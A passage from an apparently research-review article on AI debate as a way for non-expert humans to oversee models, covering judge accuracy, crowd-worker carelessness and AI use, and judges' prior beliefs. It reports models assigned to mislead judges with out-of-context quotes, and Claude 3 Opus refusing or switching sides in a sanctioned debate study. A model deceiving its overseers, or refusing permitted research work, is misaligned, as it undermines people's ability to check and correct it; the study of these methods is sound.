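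The result rules out a large benefit but not a moderate one. The 953 judgments were spread over four conditions, so each kind of debate had about 240. If the judgments were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 6 percentage points. It is probably wider, since the same 21 people judged the same 47 questions. The experiment could easily have failed to detect an improvement in accuracy from 88% to 92%, which would have removed a third of the mistakes.

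The test also covers only one kind of interaction. Judges could comment twice but couldn't extend a debate that had left them confused. At NYU, judges could extend debates, so the debates varied in length.

There are two plausible reasons why comments didn't help. First, the models already had instructions for every round (explain the context, then criticise the opponent, then rebut). The human debaters in the 2022 pilots had no such instructions, and may have needed the judge to tell them what was still unclear. Second, most mistakes came from honest debaters overlooking a good quote. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know the quote exists and may not think to ask for it.

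The experiment is a weaker test of whether questions help in consultancy, because even the static consultancies contained questions, written by GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers found no significant differences between the static and interactive versions. Debate's advantage was clearer in the static versions (p = 0.001) than in the interactive ones (p = 0.048), which might mean that human judges question a consultant better than GPT-4-Turbo did, but comparing two p-values doesn't test that.

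If judges' comments add little, static debates are much more practical. A judge in an interactive debate had to wait 30 to 60 seconds for the models to write each round. With human debaters the wait could be far longer, and the judge of the Pashkov debate blamed one mistake on their state of mind the week before.

### What a verified quote guarantees

Both experiments relied on verified quotes. In the 2024 version, a program compares each quote with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The judge sees the quote in green if the words match exactly and in yellow if they don't. Judges know to trust only the green quotes. Without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

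The program checks a quote's wording but not its meaning in context. Pashkov does tell the Cubans that he favours a disturbance near the United States, but the quote misleads because it leaves out what he does to them later. The NYU display reduced this problem by listing all the quotes in story order, which helped the judge see that the framing came after the sale.

Sixteen of the 21 judges answered a survey after the fourth pilot of the 2024 experiment, and 81% of them said they relied mostly on quotes. The researchers also tested the quotes and the debaters' arguments separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments apparently helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

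That result comes from a model judge, but it resembles what happened with people in 2022. If most of the benefit comes from the quotes, it may not carry over to questions that no quote can settle.

### Non-coders judging computer code

A group at NYU tried such questions with the models of early 2024. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the researchers wanted the debaters to understand something the judge did not, instead of just having read a text the judge had not. They again hired through Pareto, choosing five experienced judges who had judged debates for Khan and colleagues but couldn't program.

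For each question, judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. They could question the debaters and use a search engine. In each of two pilots, the five judges completed ten debates and ten consultancies on the same four questions.

| Pilot | Questions | Debaters | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
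| First | Easier | GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second | Harder | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Debate did slightly worse, but a difference of 16 to 19 out of 20 would arise by chance about a third of the time.

The researchers stopped because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. For example, one program counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", so the correct output for "Hello world" was 0. A consultant defending the answer 1 told the judge that the program followed an abstract, metaphorical logic, a claim that is not hard to see through even without knowing how to program.

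Both wrong verdicts after debate in the first pilot were about a more deceptive program. It appears to convert a number to another base, but it subtracts where a real conversion would divide. For 8 and base 3, it returns 222, while a real conversion would give 22. A dishonest debater can therefore make a plausible case for 22.

Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it often refused or switched to the correct side. Harder questions reduced this problem, but then the honest debater made more mistakes. The researchers gave the models a step-by-step record of what the program did, and had another copy of the model falsify the record for the dishonest side, but this helped only a little.

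*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* argues that the pilots are not evidence against debate. An experiment about supervising deceptive experts needs experts who can deceive the judges, and these experts rarely could, since judges were right in 19 of 20 consultancies. This argument is reasonable, and the researchers had planned to use consultancy as a check on their set-up. But if experimenters drop every setting in which consultancy works well, the remaining settings will tend to favour debate in the comparison.

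The judges used the search engine fewer than three times per session on average. Some searched only for the name of a variable, not realising that the programmer had made it up. A dishonest debater could in principle invent rules for the programming language, and the judge would have to look them up to notice. The judges had judged many debates about stories, but this had not taught them how to check a claim about code. One reader of the post suggested that the judges could have asked both debaters what to search for.

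Later work on code used language models as judges, with mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy if the judge was capable enough. Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions when the debaters could choose their own answers.

### Which change made the difference?

The reading-comprehension experiments differ in at least six ways:

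| | 2022, one turn | 2022, two turns | 2023, NYU | 2024, static | 2024, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the judge open the story? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Debaters | Hired writers | Hired writers | Mostly competitive debaters | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 2.7 on average | 3 | 3 |
| Can the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judges | Crowd workers | Selected freelancers | Debaters and researchers | Trained annotators | Trained annotators |
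| Compared with | Snippets alone | Snippets alone | Consultancy | Consultancy | Consultancy |
| Did debate do better? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Differences in access to the story match the differences in results perfectly, but so do differences in the comparison condition. The 2022 experiments did not include consultancy, so their debates might also have outperformed it.

Hiding the story from judges probably explains why debate helped at all. A judge who starts at about 50% accuracy can learn something from almost anyone who has read the text, and even GPT-4's weak debates in 2023 brought judges to 78%. But consultancy judges couldn't open the story either, so hiding it can't by itself explain why debate beat consultancy.

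**Debater skill** may explain part of that gap. At NYU, debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human debaters but trailed it by 2 points with GPT-4, although the judges had the same powers and none could see the story. This is the best available comparison of strong and weak debaters with human judges, but the samples are small. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a difference this large about 15% of the time. Khan and colleagues also found that human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated, though on different questions. Skill doesn't easily explain the null results of 2022, because the researchers who checked the arguments in those experiments thought they were good.

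**Length** probably matters less. Accuracy in static debates varied little across the 2024 pilots, which included both short and long arguments.

**Questions from the judge** are the only factor an experiment has tested while keeping the others the same, and they made no measurable difference.

Practice is the hardest factor to separate from the rest. Both successful experiments used judges with weeks or months of experience and paid them by the hour. Khan and colleagues also removed the judges who agreed least with the others, so it is unclear how much of the 88% accuracy came from training rather than selection. Their judges didn't obviously improve after the first two weeks, since accuracy was already within the 86–92% range in the early pilots. But the questions and debaters changed between pilots, which could have hidden some improvement.

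Whether judges need practice matters because practised judges are expensive. The 2024 experiments took more than a thousand hours of judging, which costs over $35,000 at $35 an hour. The NYU experiment took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results and produced 413 debates and consultancies. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk looking back on both studies, a member of the NYU team expected debate to need as much investment as developers already put into RLHF, including a lot of human feedback.

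A direct test would be to show untrained crowd workers the static transcripts from 2024, without the story, and compare their verdicts with those of the 21 trained judges. None of the experiments in the table included this comparison.

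## How good are crowd workers' judgments, and what do careless ones cost?

Crowd workers could judge finished debate transcripts far more cheaply than trained annotators, but some workers would not read the transcripts. Careless workers are much more common on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. When workers guess at random, the benefit of debate looks smaller than it is, but researchers can compensate by collecting more judgments. Extra judgments don't help if many workers make the same mistake, or if a chatbot chose their answers.

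### Why guessing pays

Crowd workers usually earn a fixed amount per task, so they earn more per hour by working faster. Parrish and colleagues tried to discourage guessing in their single-turn experiment by paying 15 cents for a judgment and another 40 cents if it was right. A guesser is right half the time and earns 35 cents per task on average, while a careful worker who is right 65% of the time earns 41 cents. If the careful worker takes 90 seconds per task and the guesser takes 20, the careful worker makes $16.40 an hour and the guesser makes $63.

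A penalty for wrong answers removes most of this advantage. Under the first payment scheme of the two-turn experiment, a confident wrong answer cost as much as a confident right answer earned, so guessing earned nothing on average. A judge in a hurry could still abstain immediately and collect 15 cents.

Hourly pay removes the reward for speed but doesn't reward care. The NYU judges earned an hourly wage and still ended some debates too early. None of the debate experiments compared hourly pay with payment per task, so we don't know how much hourly pay helps.

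### What screening catches

Researchers often admit only workers with high approval rates on past tasks. Parrish and colleagues required a rate of at least 98% over at least 5,000 tasks. They then gave 400 of these workers a reading test with five short passages and ten questions, and 151 scored below the required 90%. A high approval rate evidently did not ensure that a worker could or would read a short passage carefully.

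*Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* explains that academic researchers are expected to pay everyone who finishes a study. This is one reason a worker who answers carelessly can keep a low rejection rate.

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, gave crowd workers 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should tend to disagree with the other. On Prolific and Connect, a similar platform, answers to every pair were negatively correlated, though not always significantly. On Mechanical Turk, 26 of the 27 pairs had a significant positive correlation. Kay then tested approval records by recruiting only Mechanical Turk workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%, and again found positive correlations for 26 pairs.

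Attention checks improved these data but did not fix them. Kay excluded people who answered too fast, gave the same answer many times in a row, or ignored instructions such as "Choose strongly disagree for this item". This removed 47% of the unfiltered sample and 61% of the sample with good records. After these exclusions, 18 pairs in the unfiltered sample and 7 in the sample with good records had a significant positive correlation.

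A reading test is harder to pass by luck than an approval filter. Someone guessing among four options would almost never get nine out of ten questions right. But the test only shows that a worker can read carefully when passing earns a bonus, and the worker may stop trying afterwards.

Catch trials keep testing workers during the main task, but those in the single-turn experiment could miss many guessers. A worker who guessed every answer had a 50% chance of getting at least three of the first five catch trials right, which was enough to stay in. It would also take around 50 tasks to see five catch trials. In the published data, workers judged an average of about 23 questions per condition, so many guessers could have finished before the researchers could remove them. The fact that only 6.2% of workers were removed is therefore weaker evidence of attentiveness than it seems.

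Attentive people can also fail attention checks. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, mention a check that asked people to respond to the statement "All my friends are aliens". One participant gave an answer that was wrong but not careless: "we're all aliens if there's other life out there".

Feedback might help workers who are already trying. In the single-turn experiment, workers who did at least 50 tasks in a condition improved by about 4 percentage points. Everyone received feedback, so this gain may have come from practice alone. Nobody could give such feedback on questions whose answers are unknown.

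Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend giving many people a baseline study, then inviting only those who did well to the main one. Parrish and colleagues had screened the pilot judges for their single-turn experiment in a similar way. Of 140 workers who took a long reading test, 77 passed, and 57 of those qualified after a trial run with extra catch trials. Such screening removes many careless workers before they contribute any data, but the remaining judges are no longer typical crowd workers.

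### How the platforms compare

Douglas and colleagues gave the same survey to about 500 people on each platform they tested. On Mechanical Turk, Prolific and CloudResearch, they paid each participant $0.96 and required an approval rate of at least 95%. They divided their spending on each platform by the number of people who gave meaningful answers, which came to $1.90 per person on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch and $4.36 on Mechanical Turk.

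These prices include platform fees of 30% on Prolific and 20% on Mechanical Turk. The prices imply that roughly two thirds of respondents on Prolific gave high-quality data, compared with about a quarter on Mechanical Turk.

More recently, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) compared 5,200 respondents from ten platforms in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They found that platforms with their own pool of participants provided better data than those that pass on participants from elsewhere. The platforms with their own pools had higher nominal prices but cost the least per good response.

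Gordon works at Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, which is a reason for some caution about the result. Douglas and colleagues describe an earlier dispute in which researchers connected with Prolific ranked it first after switching off many of CloudResearch's quality filters. But Douglas and colleagues, who had no ties to any platform, also found much better data on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk.

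These results don't show that the judges in the single-turn experiment were mostly guessing. They were right about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their reading test was also much stricter than the filters in these comparisons. A new debate experiment on Mechanical Turk would still need to show that its workers were paying attention.

### How many judgments make up for the careless ones?

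Suppose that attentive judges are right 84% of the time after debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, as in the NYU experiment. The number of judgments needed in each condition is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The factor 7.85 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. It is the square of the sum of the standard values for that test and that chance of detection, about 1.96 and 0.84. With accuracies of 84% and 74%, n is 257.

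Suppose a share g of the judgments are coin flips and the rest are right with probability p. Since a coin flip is right half the time, the observed accuracy is (1 − g)p + g/2. The g/2 is the same in both conditions and cancels out when we subtract one accuracy from the other, so the observed difference is 1 − g times the difference without coin flips.

| Share of coin flips | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy | Difference | Judgments needed per condition |
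|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 74.0% | 10 points | 257 |
| 10% | 80.6% | 71.6% | 9 points | 349 |
| 30% | 73.8% | 66.8% | 7 points | 665 |
| 50% | 67.0% | 62.0% | 5 points | 1,434 |

Researchers would do better to discard careless judgments if they could identify every one. If 30% of judgments were coin flips, an experiment that discarded them would need to collect 367 judgments to end up with 257 good ones, while an experiment that kept everything would need 665.

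The catch trials from the single-turn experiment allow a rough estimate of g, the share of judgments that were random guesses. If workers fail catch trials only when they guess, their expected score is 1 − g/2, so the median score of 88.9% would put g at about 22%. The true share was probably lower, because attentive workers sometimes fail catch trials too. Even at 22%, a real benefit of 10 points would have appeared as almost 8 points, which the experiment was large enough to detect. Random guessing is therefore unlikely to explain why the experiment found no benefit from the arguments.

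But a worker who passes the catch trials and ignores the arguments is equally accurate with and without the arguments. If 30% of workers do this, the measured effect of the arguments shrinks by 30%, just as it would if those workers answered at random, but overall accuracy may not fall at all.

### Repeated judgments are worth less

The formula assumes that judgments are independent, but those by the same worker are not, because someone who guesses once will probably guess again. Suppose that 30% of workers guess on every question, and that each worker judges ten questions in only one condition. Each condition then needs about 1,190 judgments instead of 665, because one condition may get more of the guessers by chance.

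Researchers can avoid this by having every worker judge in both conditions. Workers who guess then lower accuracy equally in both, and about 640 judgments per condition are enough if each worker makes ten judgments in each condition. Khan and colleagues used a similar design with their trained judges.

A similar problem arises when many workers judge the same transcript, because a misleading quote that fools one reader will probably fool others. If the correlation between judgments of one transcript is ρ, m judgments give only as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, 50 judgments are equivalent to between 8 and 9 independent ones, and even a million are equivalent to no more than 10. After the first few readers, researchers therefore learn more by adding new questions than by showing the same transcripts to more people.

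### Errors that more workers do not cure

Kay points out that many careless workers give the same response to one item after another instead of choosing at random. This can make responses to contradictory statements positively correlated. In a debate experiment, some workers might always click on the first answer. If the experimenters randomise the order of the answers, this does no more harm than choosing at random, because the first answer is right half the time.

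Randomising the order doesn't help if workers prefer longer arguments, as the judges in the single-turn experiment slightly did. If the honest side writes more in debates than in consultancies, this preference makes debate look better than it is.

Workers may also be more careless in one condition than in the other. Suppose attentive judges are right 80% of the time in both conditions, but workers guess at random on 10% of the debates and 30% of the consultancies, perhaps because the consultancies are duller. Observed accuracy would then be 77% for debate and 71% for consultancy. The 6-point difference comes entirely from carelessness, and a larger sample would only make it look more certain. Researchers can check for this by comparing catch-trial scores between conditions.

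Attentive people also make systematic mistakes. UK AISI treats these as a separate research problem because they can end up in the signal that trains a model. The causes it lists include limited attention, flawed reasoning and cognitive biases.

For example, suppose a wrong answer is so tempting that careful workers choose it 60% of the time. With 100 workers, researchers would estimate accuracy on this question at 40%, give or take about 10 points. With 10,000, the margin would shrink to 1 point, but a model trained on the verdicts would still learn to defend the wrong answer. A false belief that most workers share can cause the same problem across a whole set of questions.

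### Workers who ask a chatbot

Most debate experiments with human judges are meant to measure how well people judge without other help. A worker who pastes the debate into a chatbot defeats this purpose, even if the chatbot gives the right answer.

Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between a third and almost half of Mechanical Turk workers used language models on a summarising task. The most direct evidence since then suggests a much lower rate for ordinary studies on Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to the 712,930 submissions they made to Prolific studies between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers used ChatGPT for 1% of these submissions, and this share did not detectably rise over time.

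The true rate could be higher or lower. Everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the estimate. But about three quarters also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers could not see those conversations.

Crowd workers may use chatbots more for debate judging than for the average study. Workers used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid tasks. About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, including reading comprehension, and about half involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which are the usual forms of a debate verdict. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers checks only open-ended responses, so it would not catch a worker who asked a chatbot which side to choose.

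Workers also risk little by using AI. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision in studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

Workers appear to use AI much more on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones on both platforms in 2025, with about 50 people on each. They looked for workers who copied the questions and pasted in long answers, and asked workers whether they had used AI. They flagged 8% of the Prolific workers and more than 80% of the Mechanical Turk workers, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%. The samples are small and the method can make mistakes, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

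Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific workers not to use AI and flagged none of them, though the drop from four flagged workers to none could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copy and paste, which reduced language model use but also lowered data quality.

Only 67% of the flagged workers passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others, although the leading chatbots answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect these workers used chatbots for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. A judge who did the same in a debate experiment would submit a random verdict with a fluent explanation. Asking judges to explain their verdicts is therefore a less reliable check than it used to be.

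### Automated respondents

Some crowd workers may be programs that complete a whole study without a person. Gordon and colleagues detected such programs in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere. Most resembled old-fashioned bots more than language models. Retraction Watch reported that their test, which Prolific developed, had correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and all 124 completed by people. Differences between human respondents affected data quality several times more than automated respondents did.

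*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that the share of participants who failed tests designed to detect AI ranged from 6% to 41% across seven online platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the online failures may have come from careless people rather than AI, since carelessness is presumably rarer when a researcher is in the room.

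AI use may also become harder to detect. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) describes tests on answers revised by AI, answers written entirely by AI, and surveys completed by AI agents imitating a particular person. Existing methods could detect fully AI-written answers but did little better than chance on the agents. A new method based on patterns across all of a respondent's answers did better but was still far from reliable. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, concludes that agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks.

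For a debate experiment, the harm depends on how many verdicts come from AI and how accurate they are. If AI chose 1% of the verdicts, it could change accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. If it instead chose 20% of them and was right 95% of the time in both conditions, the NYU accuracies of 84% and 74% would become 86% and 78%. The judges would look more accurate than they are, and the smaller gap would make debate look less useful.

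Workers' use of AI could also make debate look more useful than it is, if the AI's verdicts improve more with debate than people's do. Sehgal and colleagues cite two simulations of AI help in other kinds of research. It made an effect look smaller in one and larger in the other, so researchers can't assume that AI help only makes a benefit look smaller, as random guessing does.

A chatbot can also remove the judge's disadvantage of depending on the debaters for evidence. The story about the space pilot Si Pond is on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so a worker could ask a chatbot about it, and the chatbot might know it from training or find it online.

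Sehgal and colleagues found that 21 people, 5% of the workers, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of assisted submissions would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. Vetting workers across many studies may therefore be more effective than inspecting single answers. Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub* lists further checks, such as asking participants to type four numbers from a short video and looking for several responses from one device. These checks help confirm that a person took part, but not that the person compared the two arguments.

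### What a judgment costs

In the single-turn experiment, a judgment cost about 43 cents, or 52 cents with Mechanical Turk's 20% fee. The reading test cost another $1,049 before fees, or about $5.40 for each of the 194 judges who then took part. The judgments were cheap partly because the arguments were short. Judging a 900-word debate on Prolific would cost $1.30, including a 30% fee, if a worker earning $12 an hour needed five minutes to read and judge it.

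Khan and colleagues' trained annotators cost roughly $10 per judgment. This assumes a thousand hours at $35, spread over about 3,300 judgments in the pilots and the main experiment. The following comparison assumes that none of the annotators guess but 30% of the crowd workers' judgments are coin flips:

| | Crowd workers | Trained annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments needed per condition | 665 | 257 |
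| Cost per judgment | $1.30 | About $10 |
| Cost of two conditions | About $1,700 | About $5,100 |

By this calculation, crowd workers are cheaper unless more than about 57% of their judgments are random guesses. They are also faster. Kay collected 600 responses on Mechanical Turk in two days, and Sehgal and colleagues recruited 2,500 people on Prolific in one day for a separate survey. Khan and colleagues needed four weeks to collect the 953 judgments in their main experiment.

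The comparison leaves out the work of designing and checking a crowd study. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, argue that a careful study on Mechanical Turk is not necessarily cheaper than one in person. The comparison also assumes that debate helps attentive crowd workers as much as it helps trained annotators. If debate helps only practised judges, a crowd study will not detect the benefit, however many workers it recruits.

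Interactive debates between people cost much more. If a debate takes an hour and each debater earns $30, the rate Barnes advertised in 2020, the debaters alone cost $60 for a single live verdict. Showing the transcript to 50 crowd workers afterwards would add about $65, at $1.30 each. But all 50 would be judging the same debate, so their verdicts would be weak evidence about how debate works on other questions.

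UK AISI has called for research on how to design human studies and for small trials before larger ones. It also asks whether giving judges more time improves training enough to make up for collecting fewer judgments. A small trial could compare crowd workers with trained judges on the same static transcripts under different time limits.

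## Do crowd workers' prior beliefs decide the verdict, and can panels correct them?

Averaging over many judgments cancels out random guesses, but not a false belief that many judges share. In two recent experiments, researchers asked crowd workers for their answers before and after a debate, and most kept their initial answer. Debate corrected mistaken judges about as often as consultancy did, and its advantage was that judges rarely abandoned a correct answer. A majority vote can improve on individual verdicts, but only if the judges are usually right and make different mistakes.

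### A debate about supersonic aircraft

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues report results from 507 Prolific participants, who each took part in one debate or consultancy. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as exoplanets, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft.

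Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used these answers to balance the groups so that roughly half the judges began with a false background belief. Participants then chose between two more specific statements and said how confident they were. In the aircraft example, the correct statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The incorrect statement is that the United States funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. People who think supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to choose the incorrect statement.

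Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest debater argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The debate had no hidden text or verified quotes, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde could rely only on what the debaters said.

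The debate judges read a finished transcript and could not ask questions, while the consultancy judges could question their adviser during the session. The consultancy judges also had less to read, since one adviser wrote at most 300 words and two debaters wrote up to 600. Pay averaged £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy. Any difference in results between the two conditions could therefore come from the presence of an opposing debater, the extra text, the lack of questions or the pay.

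### Did debate do better than consultancy?

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant increase (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). Nineteen of the 92 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the change was not significant.

The debate group started well below chance, so more than half of its gain only brought it up to 50%. Comparing final accuracies is therefore fairer than comparing gains. After debate, 53 of 92 judges were right, and after consultancy, 39 of 80 were, a difference of 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −6 to 24, p ≈ .25). The consultancy group also had a larger share of judges with a correct background belief (60%, against 51%). Weighting judges with correct and incorrect beliefs equally increases the difference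 to 11 points, which is still not significant (p ≈ .14).

The change in accuracy differs between the conditions by a rough test (p ≈ .03), but this test is biased towards the group that had more room to improve. The experiment is good evidence that judges became more accurate after reading a debate, but much weaker evidence that debate left them more accurate than a single adviser would have.

Two other groups also read debates and gave a verdict before discussing it with anyone, so their results are a useful check:

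| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 points |
| Debate, later discussed with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | +11.0 points |
| Debate, later discussed with two language models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | +3.8 points |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 points |

Together, the 324 judges who read a debate went from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 16). This is a better estimate than the first group's 16-point gain because the combined group started close to chance.

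The 58.6% accuracy is still low compared with the 88% that Khan and colleagues' trained judges reached with verified quotes. The crowd workers had to decide which of two confident models to believe about a subject they didn't know. Their low accuracy suggests that few of them looked up the answers, though that would have been easy for questions like these.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes beliefs about related questions. Another 89 judges read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different one, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no benefit.

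### Judges with strong views on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. They surveyed 650 people on Prolific about it and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed factual claims from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles.

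Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing reference material. Judges could question the debaters after each round, and could also question the single adviser in consultancy. A session took about 11 minutes. The team collected 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy, but the average number per person implies that only about 51 of the 68 judges judged debates, so the two conditions didn't have quite the same judges.

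Overall, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate did 4 to 10 points better than consultancy across the two subjects.

A judge's general views made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. Sceptics were only about 2 points less accurate than mainstream judges, both before the debates (62.0%) and after them (69.0%). This is probably because the claims were narrower than the views. For example, one claim correctly stated that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks, but someone who firmly believes in masks might reject it because it sounds like an attack on masks.

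Consultancy raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3% but lowered mainstream judges' accuracy, so debate's advantage over consultancy looked larger for mainstream judges. Rahman and colleagues emphasise this difference in their summary, but it was not statistically significant in their model (p = .13), so it is too early to conclude that debate helps people with mainstream views more.

### Debate mostly protects correct answers

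Final accuracy combines two effects, because judges can abandon wrong answers or right ones. The published figures make it possible to separate them for all of Carro's judges and for Rahman's mainstream judges:

| | Right at first, wrong at the end | Wrong at first, right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, debate | 13% | 43% |
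| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, consultancy | 36% | 42% |

The percentages in each column are shares of the judges (or sessions) that started out right or wrong. In both experiments, debate and consultancy corrected similar shares of the mistaken judges, but consultancy misled about three or four times as many of the judges who started out right as debate did.

A consultant who defends a wrong answer faces no opposition. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges ended with the right answer in 84% of sessions with an honest consultant but only 37% with a dishonest one. In a debate, by contrast, a judge who starts with the right answer always hears somebody defend it.

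In debate, a judge who starts with a wrong answer also hears somebody defend it, which may be why debate corrects no more people than consultancy does. Strong beliefs were the hardest to correct. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who were less than 40% confident in a wrong answer switched 62% of the time, while those who were at least 70% confident switched 33% of the time. Judges that confident switched 42% of the time in consultancy, but the difference between 33% and 42% could easily be chance. In Carro's experiments, judges with low initial confidence gained about 4 points more from debate than confident ones, but this difference wasn't significant either.

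Background beliefs mattered more in Carro's experiments than in Rahman's, because the researchers designed each wrong statement to fit the false background belief. Among the 92 judges in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% for those with a correct belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% for those with a false one. Debate narrowed the gap, but judges with a false belief still did worse than a coin flip on average.

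### How far can we trust a confident judge?

In Carro's experiment, consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

Confidence after a debate helped somewhat to identify reliable verdicts. Of the pooled verdicts from people who had read debates, 61.3% were correct. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, this rose to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 barely improved accuracy (75.0%) and left only 27.6% of the verdicts. If a developer trained on those, a quarter of the training verdicts would still be wrong.

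Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence ratings were slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

### Judges who expect the model to be right

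In these experiments, the consultant was wrong about half the time. Supervisors of a real AI system usually know it is right more often than not, and this belief can bias them too. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can find a model's mistakes when they expect few of them.

The team hired 106 British freelancers through Upwork and gave each of them 48 hard questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, were told that the model was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

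GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants spent around 16 hours each on research and were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. One participant wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions it listed would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

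Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. But some of the added confidence was reasonable. If a model is usually right, and a search that would probably have exposed a mistake finds none, the model's answer is more likely to be correct. The participants seem to have overestimated how likely their searches were to expose a mistake.

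A debate opponent could help by supplying the contrary evidence that judges fail to find. The main experiment didn't test this, but a preliminary one with 192 Prolific participants came closer. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions, and half also read arguments it had written for both answers. Neither group outperformed the model, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the model, and those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, so the arguments may have helped a little.

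### A positive result that may not involve oversight

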